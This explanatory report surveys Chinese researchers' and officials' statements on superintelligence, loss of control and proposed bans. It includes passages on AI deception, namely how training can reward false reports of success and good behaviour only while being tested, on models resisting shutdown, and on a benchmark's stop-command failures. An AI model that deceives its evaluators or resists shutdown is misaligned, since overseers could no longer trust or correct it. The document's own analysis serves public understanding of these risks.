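# What Chinese AI researchers and officials say about superintelligence and about banning it

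## What is being warned about, and who speaks for China?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many leading AI companies say it is their goal, and a growing number of scientists and public figures think it could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. China is the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI, so a ban or slowdown that left China out would be unlikely to last. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, dates the first public concern among China's elite scientists to around 2020. By October 2023, President Xi Jinping was saying that AI must remain under human control.

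How much such remarks reveal about Beijing's intentions depends on exactly what the speaker warned of or asked for, and whether they had authority to speak for the state.

### Superintelligence, AGI and loss of control

The definition of superintelligence above comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The idea is much older. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person's intellect, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026).

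Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, a lower level than superintelligence. Researchers usually expect AGI to come first, because such a system would also be able to do AI research and might improve its own design without human help, a process they call recursive self-improvement. They disagree widely about timing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans.

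Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ mainly in how severe the situation must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies the term to any risk from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's 2026 definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, is stricter. It requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

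Chinese usage is looser, and a Chinese official who warns of *shikong* (失控, literally "lose control") could mean several different things. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, records that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. The glossary's author, the military-law scholar Li Qiang, therefore proposed that a system is out of control if it fails to operate in accordance with human objectives, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition alone would cover minor failures, such as a delivery robot that keeps turning into the wrong street. Li's entry also includes terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear or biological weapons, which English-speaking researchers normally classify as misuse. The most extreme case it includes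 is a scenario from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, in which AI develops self-awareness and competes with humanity for control.

### Four different demands

People who worry about superintelligence ask for quite different things, and news reports often merge them.

A ban prohibits building something, with no planned end date. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Judging by its title, the act would be a ban in this sense.

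The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's petition want a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, which would last until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and under control and strong public support for it.

A pause or slowdown stops or delays work only temporarily. In an earlier open letter, from March 2023, the same institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

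A red line is a specific behaviour or use that is off limits while development otherwise continues. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 recommended several, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Coverage of the 2025 petition labelled it inconsistently. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) uses "ban" without qualification in its headline, though its first sentence gives the condition. The AI Safety Newsletter called the petition a "moratorium", which suggests a pause, and CBS News said it sought to "halt" development. A Chinese scientist who signed it endorsed neither a permanent ban nor a stop of fixed length. It is just as common to mistake an official's call for red lines, global rules or "human control" for a call to stop development.

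### Whose words bind Beijing

The Communist Party directs the Chinese state, so authority runs down from the party's leader. Speakers can be roughly ranked by their place in that hierarchy and by ordinary diplomatic practice.

| Who speaks | What the words can commit China to | Where the authority stops |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, and decisions of the party's Central Committee | The general line, which every ministry must then follow | Companies face no legal duty until the legislature or a regulator writes one |
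| The premier and vice premiers | The government's programme, and undertakings to other governments | They cannot depart from the party's line |
| Ministries and their spokespeople | Rules for companies in the ministry's own field; a spokesperson gives the official position of the day | One ministry cannot bind the leadership, and a spokesperson's answer has no legal force |
| Ambassadors | The position that Beijing has instructed them to present | They cannot make new policy |
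| State media | Nothing, though editors signal which themes the leadership favours | An article creates no obligation, even in the party's own newspaper |
| Former officials | Nothing | They may know how serving colleagues think, but they hold no mandate |
| Academics on advisory committees | Nothing, though they can draft wording that leaders later adopt | Officials are free to ignore the advice |

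A statement by a ministry's experts carries less authority than one by the leader, as the history of one phrase shows. In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan classes the document as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the views of the party leadership. In October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles for international governance that included almost the same words. This gave the experts' recommendation the leader's endorsement, but the principle is too broad to specify which systems a laboratory may not train.

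Party decisions can be equally general. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a gathering of party leaders that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years, called for oversight systems for AI safety. Ministries were now expected to build these systems, but, as Sheehan points out, the leaders didn't specify which threats they meant or what form the oversight should take. The commentaries that followed differed. An official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, went further and urged research on the safety and controllability of large general-purpose models. The op-ed is better evidence that such ideas had reached the party's press than of what the plenum had decided.

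For lower-ranking officials, the form of the act matters as much as the person's rank. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can conclude a treaty without special authorisation, but other officials generally need it. Most international texts on AI, however, are not treaties. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Sheehan adds that Beijing had another reason to sign, because Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making.

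Ministries and agencies have much more power to impose binding rules within China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the party's main internet regulator, issued the country's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which required providers to carry out evaluations. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson cannot issue such rules. A spokesperson's answer at a press briefing is the government's official position, but the government can revise it at the next briefing.

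It is easy to overestimate former officials' authority to speak for China. Many of them join Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between scholars and former officials from different countries, because the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

It is hard to say whether academics at state institutions speak for China. Sheehan finds that senior scientists often have a stronger voice in policy discussions in China than in the United States, because academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while company executives often dominate the American debate. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who directs a major laboratory, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Warnings from scientists with this kind of access are worth reading closely, but they are not statements of government policy.

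Zeng Yi, one of the best-known Chinese voices on superintelligence, holds several posts. According to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a profile from a Singapore government website, he is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a board member of a national committee on AI governance. UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, also lists a fellowship at that institute and a briefing to the Security Council. He can correctly be called a government adviser, but he speaks for himself unless he says otherwise. The same caution applies to bodies such as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

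### The two UN bodies

Chinese members of two United Nations bodies with similar names serve as individuals, but readers may mistake them for China's representatives.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how the world might govern AI. Its 39 members came from 33 countries. According to the UN, they served "in their personal capacity", though some also held government office at the time, including the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group proposed a permanent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

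The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists two Chinese members from Chinese institutions:

- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, who also serves as an expert on a committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of the group's proposal. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve for three years, again in a personal capacity, and assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The UN's *FAQ* states that the Panel represents no country and will not set rules or enforce standards, so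 it could not ban superintelligence.

The UN's *Panel Members* names two members from China:

- Song Haitao, whom Li (2026), in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*, a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, links to Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.
- Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and, since July 2023, director of Zhejiang Lab.

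Neither Zeng nor Zhang sits on the new Panel. The Singapore page of April 2025 still describes Zeng as an expert of the Advisory Body, although that group had finished its work months earlier.

Governments did have a hand in the selection. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, capped membership at two people per nationality, and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. It made the appointments itself in February 2026. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), reported that all members would be independent of any government. The Trump administration was not persuaded, and the Inquirer quoted its representative as refusing to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Because Song and Wang serve as individuals, Beijing need not answer for what they say. But UN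 rules cannot ensure that a laboratory director in China feels free to contradict Beijing.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Foreign readers see most Chinese statements in translation, but one central word, *anquan* (安全), has no exact English equivalent. It covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents and unintended harm, and security, meaning protection against enemies and disorder. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), uses safety for harm that a system may do to its surroundings and security for harm that outside threats may do to the system. Chinese engineers use *anquan* both for a car's failure to recognise a hazard, which is a safety problem, and for a hacker's reprogramming of the car, which is a security problem.

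In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress national security and criminal misuse. Zhao, a researcher at Wuhan University, cites this example because the Chinese versions of both names use the same word for "safety" and "security". Zhao wants scholars and engineers to adopt a separate word for security, *anbao* (安保), but would keep the established titles of laws and standards, so the ambiguity in official documents would remain.

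The Third Plenum's clause on AI, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, shows how Beijing's intentions can be hard to read because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The party's official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", which will make a reader in London or Washington think of tests for models that might slip out of human control. The grammar also permits "establish a system for supervising AI security", which will make the same reader think of hackers, foreign interference or politically forbidden content.

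Context narrows the choice somewhat. Sheehan notes that the clause appears in a subsection on public security governance, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety and biosecurity, while the party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but not which ones. On the other hand, the words immediately before the clause concern cybersecurity, which in Chinese is "network" followed by the same word, *anquan*. The official translators therefore translated *anquan* in two different ways almost side by side.

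They did much the same in the AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024. The English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) has "safety" in the title and "sustainable security" in the first principle. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context does not show which is meant, as in the party leaders' long-used phrase that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". He judges that "controllable" in its earlier uses referred mainly to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, rather than to the technical safety of the systems.

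## What have Zeng Yi and Xue Lan said about superintelligence?

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan have made many of their statements about advanced AI in English, so foreign readers rarely have to guess whether they mean "safety" or "security", both of which are *anquan* in Chinese. Both men signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 petition on superintelligence. Zeng, who works on brain-inspired AI, mostly asks why a superintelligence would treat people well, while Xue, a scholar of science and technology policy at Tsinghua University, mostly asks why governments are responding so slowly.

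### Zeng's warnings from 2023 to 2025

Zeng raised the possibility of human extinction at the UN Security Council in July 2023. According to the official record of the meeting, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, the Council invited him as a briefer from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. He therefore spoke as an outside expert, not for the Chinese delegation.

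Zeng told the Council that AI could replace humankind and cause its extinction in both the short term and the long term, for different reasons. In the short term, people have no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and the AI does not understand life or death. In the long term, according to his own text of the speech (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, *AI for the good of international peace and security*, 2023), "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought giving it such reasons might take decades. The UN's summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*, leaves out the long-term reason and attributes the risk in both periods to human weakness. Anyone who relies on the summary will miss that Zeng was worried about superintelligence itself more than two years before he signed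 the petition.

Zeng also made practical requests, according to the text published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (2023). He said that people should never trust generative AI to make decisions for them and that humans must keep effective control of every weapon system that uses AI. He added that this control would fail if operators had more information than they could take in.

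Zeng compares humans to ants to explain his long-term worry about superintelligence. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, a newsletter's transcript of a 2026 panel in Washington, records Senator Sanders reading out Zeng's remark: "The superintelligence of the future may see humans as humans see ants today." Zeng replied that he says this in most of his talks. The danger in the comparison is indifference more than hatred, since people rarely hate ants but will build a road over their nest. Zeng uses it mainly to criticise people, though, asking why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans are unkind to other forms of life.

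In April 2025 he gave a fuller answer to that question in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). AI developers usually try to make their systems follow human intentions and values, which they call alignment. With current chatbots, they often do this by asking people to rate answers and training the system to produce more of the answers people prefer. Zeng and his colleagues argue that this would fail with a superintelligence, because people could not judge its work well enough to give useful feedback. They also doubt that a weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one, because the stronger one might deceive it.

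Zeng and colleagues propose two safeguards that would support each other. The first is external oversight, in which automated tools look for and explain differences between an AI's values and human ones, while humans keep the final decision. The second is to build AI with a sense of self, an ability to infer what others think and feel, and empathy. Such an AI would avoid hurting people because it understood what hurting them meant. They compare this process to teaching a child and stress that it has to start while AI is still controllable.

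They call this "co-alignment" because humans would have to change their values too. They see no reason why a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for rights, including privacy, dignity and continued existence. They think it would have good reasons to live in harmony with people if people prepared well, but they accept that nothing would guarantee this.

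The proposal is a roadmap, and the paper reports no experiment of its own showing that it would work. It does cite early studies in which simple agents with this kind of empathy put others' interests first. It also concedes that an AI good at reading other minds could use the skill to deceive people. A sense of self creates another problem, because an AI that values its own existence has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper doesn't explain how humans would keep the final decision in that case.

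### What Zeng told the Capitol Hill panel

Senator Bernie Sanders convened the panel in Washington on the evening of 29 April 2026, which was the morning of 30 April in Beijing. Zeng and Xue joined from China. The other two speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

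Sanders first asked whether prominent scientists were exaggerating when they warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Tegmark put the risk well above 20% if development continued without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acted. Zeng agreed that the danger was serious but gave no figure. He said he had called for superintelligence to stop because there was still no "scientific evidence and a practical way" to keep it safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and because the world was not ready for it.

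This argument puts the burden of proof on the developers. Zeng only needs to show that nobody can yet give good evidence that a superintelligence wouldn't kill people, not that it would or how likely that is.

Zeng then said that AI could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence, because people misunderstand the AI they already have. Companies encourage the public to believe that their systems truly understand things, or even have emotions. When Zeng once told a journalist that AI has no feelings, the journalist said he didn't believe him. Zeng thinks current systems process information without knowing what people mean by words such as "love", so people who trust them as they would a person can't predict when or how the systems will hurt them.

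When Sanders asked how AI could escape human control, Zeng described two routes:

- **People hand over decisions.** With older AI, and with the first language models, a person decided whether and how to use what the system produced. If people let the system decide instead, Zeng said, it can very easily get out of control.
- **People can't tell when to step in.** AI may work too fast for anyone to spot a danger in time, or its behaviour may be too hard to interpret. People then lose the chance to intervene, even if they have kept the formal right to do so.

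Krueger instead described autonomous systems whose goals differ slightly from the ones their makers intended, and which resist being shut down because that would stop them from achieving those goals. Zeng's two routes don't require an AI to want anything, which fits his view that current systems have no real understanding. They are also easier for a government to act on, because it doesn't have to know what goes on inside a machine to forbid people from delegating certain decisions to it. Zeng gave the example of nuclear weapons, saying there was no reason to let AI make decisions about them.

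Towards the end of the discussion, he called on scientists to tell the public the truth, independently of commercial interests, and on governments to move from consensus to measures that are technically feasible and acceptable to society. He did not say what those measures should be, or who would check that a laboratory had stopped.

### The 94 classes of threat

Zeng told the panel that his institute had found 94 classes of AI safety threat through a project called ForesightSafety Bench, and that each had a counterpart in human society. He argued that AI is therefore a mirror, because it learns bad behaviour from human data and reproduces it. He predicted that AI would be capable of every kind of harmful behaviour that people have ever shown.

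ForesightSafety Bench is a benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests for comparing AI models. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, a paper that Zeng co-wrote with funding from Beijing's city government, explain how they built it. They surveyed earlier benchmarks, sorted the risks into a hierarchy and wrote new tests where they saw gaps. The 94 classes are thus categories that the researchers chose, and the number would change if they divided the subject differently. It is made up as follows:

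- 30 classes cover harmful content, such as hate speech and leaks of private data.
- 24 cover eight sectors, such as finance and healthcare, with three classes each.
- 5 cover AI agents that act on their own.
- 28 cover science, robots, social behaviour and the environment, with seven classes each.
- 7 cover catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control, self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction.

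Most of the benchmark therefore has little to do with superintelligence. For the last seven classes, the researchers gave 22 AI models written scenarios and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were unsafe. GPT-4o was also one of the 22, so it judged its own answers. The test measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, which may differ from what it would do in a real one.

Tong and colleagues conclude that risks such as power-seeking grow disproportionately as models gain autonomy and the ability to plan. Their tests of catastrophic risk don't establish this, because they compare different models and never vary how much autonomy a given model has. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, as these average rates of unsafe answers across the seven classes show:

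| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 61% | GPT-5.2: 15% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 63% | Gemini 3 Flash Preview: 28% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 35% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 52% | Kimi K2.5: 27% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 56% | Llama 4 Maverick: 43% |
| ByteDance | Doubao Seed 1.6: 65% | Doubao Seed 1.8: 68% |

These figures don't prove that the newer models are safer in practice. GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers to the questions about loss of control and power-seeking, but it failed every time in a separate test of whether models obey a human's command to stop during a long task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed that test 2% of the time.

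The paper also doesn't contain the comparison with human society that Zeng described to Sanders. The researchers didn't match the 94 classes to human misconduct or trace any behaviour to a model's training data. Some classes, such as fraud and manipulation, have obvious human counterparts, and a loose enough comparison would fit nearly all of them, since people also cheat in tests and ignore orders to stop. But a human counterpart doesn't show that the AI learned the behaviour from humans. An AI might cheat in a test simply because its developers rewarded high scores and left a flaw in the test. If so, cleaning its training data would not solve the problem.

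### Do Gödel and Turing rule out safe AI?

Zeng also told the panel that people may never be able to create AI that is 100% safe, and he called this "a scientific fact". His argument starts with the German mathematician David Hilbert, who in the 1920s wanted to put all of mathematics on a secure formal basis. Hilbert hoped for a system of axioms and rules with three properties:

- It would be consistent, so that nobody could derive a contradiction from it.
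- It would be complete, so that one could prove or disprove every statement in its language.
- It would be decidable, so that a mechanical procedure could determine whether any given statement had a proof.

According to Zeng, the logician Kurt Gödel and the mathematician Alan Turing showed that these properties do not hold, so mathematically provable, 100% safe AI may be unachievable.

His summary of the mathematics is slightly too strong. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. He also proved that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, which does not mean that it is inconsistent. In 1936 Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing's result, about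 what is now called the halting problem, has the closest connection to AI safety.

Zeng didn't explain the connection, but a standard argument supplies it:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect safety checker. It accepts any program and always answers correctly whether that program will ever do some forbidden thing, such as send a command to launch a missile.
2. Take any program P and any input x. Write a new program, Q, that first runs P on x in isolation, so that P cannot send the command itself. Q sends the launch command only if P stops.
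3. Q is therefore unsafe if P stops on x, and safe if P runs for ever.
4. The checker's answer about Q would reveal whether P stops. Because this would work for every program and every input, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

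The argument shows that no single checker can be right about all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular AI system is impossible to verify. A program that prints one word and stops, for example, will clearly never launch a missile. Engineers have proved much harder things, such as that seL4, the core code of an operating system, does what its specification requires.

Turing's result still allows a less ambitious checker, which would approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, including some harmless ones. A cautious regulator might be satisfied with that. Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, someone could check every state a finite machine can reach, but for a modern AI system this would take impossibly long.

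Much of Zeng's conclusion still holds, but for other reasons. A proof can show only that a system meets its specification, and nobody has written a mathematical definition of "does not harm humanity". An AI system's effects also depend on people and events outside the computer, which engineers can't fully describe in advance. And, as Tegmark told the panel, developers "grow" today's large models from a simple architecture and huge amounts of data and computing power, without understanding how the result works. He had stopped his own research into the inner workings of models because companies were much closer to building something uncontrollable than scientists were to understanding it.

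These obstacles are strong reasons to follow Zeng's advice to "maximize the level of safety" rather than expect perfection. However, some of them may shrink as the tools improve, so they don't prove that perfect safety is impossible.

Because of this difference, the ban on superintelligence that Zeng calls for could be temporary. He asks for evidence that superintelligence is "safe enough", which developers could provide one day, and he told the panel that people had a chance to make AI as safe as possible "before we move up". The ban would be permanent if developers had to prove safety before going ahead and no AI could ever be proved safe.

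### Zeng's hope for a "super altruistic" AI

Zeng's answer to Sanders about the ants shows what he hopes will happen after that. Krueger had just argued that a superintelligence built with current technology would most likely wipe out humans, much as humans have wiped out other species. Zeng respectfully disagreed. He argued that the comparison describes people as they are now, and that people can become better. If they learn to treat animals with more empathy, he said, they'll have a chance to teach AI to do the same. He said a superintelligence could be "super evil", but it could also be "super altruistic" and show compassion for a less powerful human species.

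Zeng explained the task using the ideas of Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher whom he and his colleagues had also cited in their 2025 paper. In his account, an AI contains neither good nor evil before training, and human data puts both into it. Developers now want AI to know good from evil, which Zeng thinks is very hard for a system that has no real understanding. The final challenge is to get a superintelligence to do good and eliminate evil.

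Zeng told Sanders, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI." He objected that developers had designed the current kind without properly considering its effect on society. He opposes building superintelligence now but would welcome a different kind later, in what he calls a symbiotic society of humans, AI, animals and other living things.

Tegmark, who signed the same petition, told the panel he wants AI that is narrow and controllable, with humans staying in charge of the Earth. Zeng asked whether humans would remain at the top of the pyramid or evolve together with AI, and he clearly preferred the second. The two men can agree that nobody should build superintelligence today, but they might well disagree about building it if somebody found a way to make it safe.

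Zeng's hope depends on whether AI would follow a better human example. A system could learn to describe compassion perfectly without being moved by it. Zeng partly accepts this, which is why he wants to build AI with a sense of self and emotional empathy. He told the panel that creating an altruistic AI would take a scientific breakthrough. His plan also requires a moral change in billions of people.

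In 2023 Zeng thought that giving a superintelligence a reason to protect people might take decades. At the panel, Krueger guessed that companies might build one in about five years. If both are right, Zeng's hopeful future would require someone to hold the companies back in the meantime.

### Xue Lan on slow and fragmented governance

In his answers to Sanders, Xue talked about why governments had failed to deal with the dangers of AI together. He said countries had been trying through the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, the United Nations, and many regional and bilateral projects, but that these efforts were fragmented and less effective than they should be. He didn't mention superintelligence or estimate the chance of extinction.

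He gave three reasons. The risks are so uncertain that people may not foresee them. AI changes much faster than the rules for it, which he called the "pacing problem". Political rivalry makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together.

Xue also described Chinese policy in terms of the pacing problem. He said China tries to balance innovation and safety by acting quickly with imperfect rules and updating them later. The country began with general principles, then passed basic laws on matters such as personal data, and later issued rules for particular technologies, such as generative AI. Companies have added voluntary commitments. Xue admitted the system still had weaknesses.

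This approach suits small harms, because regulators can learn from each mistake. It is less suited to superintelligence as Zeng describes it, because if the first mistake ended human control, nobody could update the rules. Xue preferred mild penalties except where there was "clear danger to public interest", but he didn't say whether building a superintelligence would count.

Anyone quoting Xue from the panel should compare two versions of his words. The newsletter Pekingnology transcribed the event, while his own Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua published a different text, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In the transcript, Xue describes AI as a change that people must learn to "cope with", whereas in the institute's text they must learn to "embrace" it. He also advises against heavy punishment in both versions,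 but in the transcript this applies where punishment may not work, and in the institute's text it applies where a nudge may work, which would spare companies in many more cases.

The institute also published a summary of the event, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), which presents the warning as a joint one by all four speakers. According to the summary, participants warned that current assessments may underestimate the risks. In the transcript, Tegmark and Krueger are the ones who call the well-known estimates too low. Xue does not, although his institute was evidently willing to associate him with the warning.

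### Xue on the AI race and "safe zones"

Xue called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China inaccurate. American companies often argue that regulation would make the United States lose such a race. Xue said that many leading AI companies are American or Chinese today, but that a disruptive innovation could change that completely, as it has in other industries. He described companies around the world as competing to offer the best models that are also safe and reliable.

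But Xue's alternative is still a race, and companies that fear losing it would have the same motive to cut corners. He also told the *People's Daily* a few months later that perhaps only China and the United States currently have the resources to develop the most advanced models. His rejection of a two-country race is therefore more convincing as a forecast than as a description of the industry in 2026.

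Xue's practical proposal was that the two governments find "safe zones", where they have a common interest in working together despite their rivalry. AI safety was the obvious candidate, he said, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". The Institute for AI International Governance's summary gives some examples:

- joint research on technologies that make AI safer
- mutual recognition of each other's safety standards
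- protocols that allow the two countries' systems to work together
- shared systems for monitoring risks

In the institute's version of his answers, Xue also mentioned emergency protocols. He wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI, because it would be frightening if only a few countries and companies had the most powerful tools.

The proposal wouldn't require either country to stop building more powerful AI, which makes it easier for both governments to accept. But it doesn't cover what they should do if a company comes close to superintelligence before the safety research is ready. It may also be hard to keep the zones separate from the rivalry, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to an army.

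### Xue's interview with the *People's Daily*

Xue came closer to discussing superintelligence in the *People's Daily* interview, published at the end of July 2026. In Pekingnology's translation, he divides the risks of AI into malicious use, loss of control and damage to society as a whole. He calls loss of control the most concerning and says it has already begun to emerge.

Like Zeng in 2023, Xue insisted that people must never leave value judgements to AI, but his picture of the distant future was more conventional than Zeng's. He compared the relationship between humans and AI to a partnership in which neither is the other's master. When the interviewer pointed out that humans might still need to keep their partner under control, he replied that humanity must retain "ultimate control". Zeng and his colleagues also leave the final decision to humans in their 2025 paper, but they expect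 a superintelligence to help rewrite the values behind that decision, which Xue did not suggest.

His tone towards the two governments had changed since the panel. He praised Xi Jinping's foresight and said Chinese leadership was all the more important because there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present. He defended the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body that China initiated, as a way to turn the UN's decisions into action, but didn't explain how another organisation would avoid the fragmentation he had complained about in April. This change in tone is unsurprising in the party's own newspaper, and it makes his remarks about danger more notable, because the editors chose to print those too.

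Xue told the interviewer that there was growing concern that the most advanced models might already have entered a dangerous phase, and that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. The interviewer asked if a pause could work. Xue replied that AI might begin to improve itself continuously without human engineers, and that nobody could then know how capable it would become. He said that stage "must be avoided", but did not say whether a pause could work, how to avoid that stage, or who should stop a company that was about to reach it.

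## What do other Chinese scientists, company heads and former diplomats say, and who disagrees?

### Andrew Yao's warning about deception

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He also called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes these remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, so it had reason to pick out Yao's most alarming lines.

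Yao gave part of his reasoning a month later at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees, according to *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025). A mathematician can prove that a traditional sorting algorithm will put any list of names in the right order. A large model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically, and nobody can prove much about what the model will do. Developers have to rely on tests, which a deceptive model could pass.

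Researchers usually explain the link between intelligence and deception in roughly these steps:

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour wins approval from a judge, who may be a person or another program.
2. A weak model has few ways to win approval except by doing the task, because a judge can easily spot its attempts to fake success.
3. A more capable model can learn what the judge fails to check. If a false report of success earns the same reward as real success, training will strengthen the habit of making false reports.
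4. A model that can also tell when someone is testing it may behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

This can happen without malice, but only if the model can fool its judge. Yao's "will" is therefore too strong if developers find better ways of checking. But the checking would have to improve at least as fast as the models, and without a theoretical guarantee nobody could be sure that it had.

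Yao was more guarded about loss of control. He told Jin that AGI was arriving faster than expected, but said "several experts" had argued that AI might then become smarter than humans and hard to control. He also said that people could live better if they governed AI safely. Sun (2024) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost that, at the same conference in July 2024, Yao said AI made data security 100 times harder to manage and quoted Alan Turing on the impossibility of predicting what machines will do. Yao's 2025 warning was about a more specific danger.

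### Fu Ying, Yoshua Bengio and open models

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, founded CISS, the security research centre at Tsinghua. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says CnAISDA has strengthened the position of influential figures including Fu, Yao and Xue Lan. She worries more about what rival governments would do with advanced AI than about a superintelligence's goals.

On 10 February 2025, Fu Ying spoke in Paris at an AI Action Summit side event hosted by the Tony Blair Institute. She recalled a 2019 conversation in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She had told them that people would find a way to control AI if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity. If countries used advanced AI against each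 other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

*Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, leaves out the 2019 conversation and reports only that, according to Fu, AI had the potential to beat humankind if countries faced it alone. The omission makes an older remark about the US-China relationship sound like a new forecast about AI.

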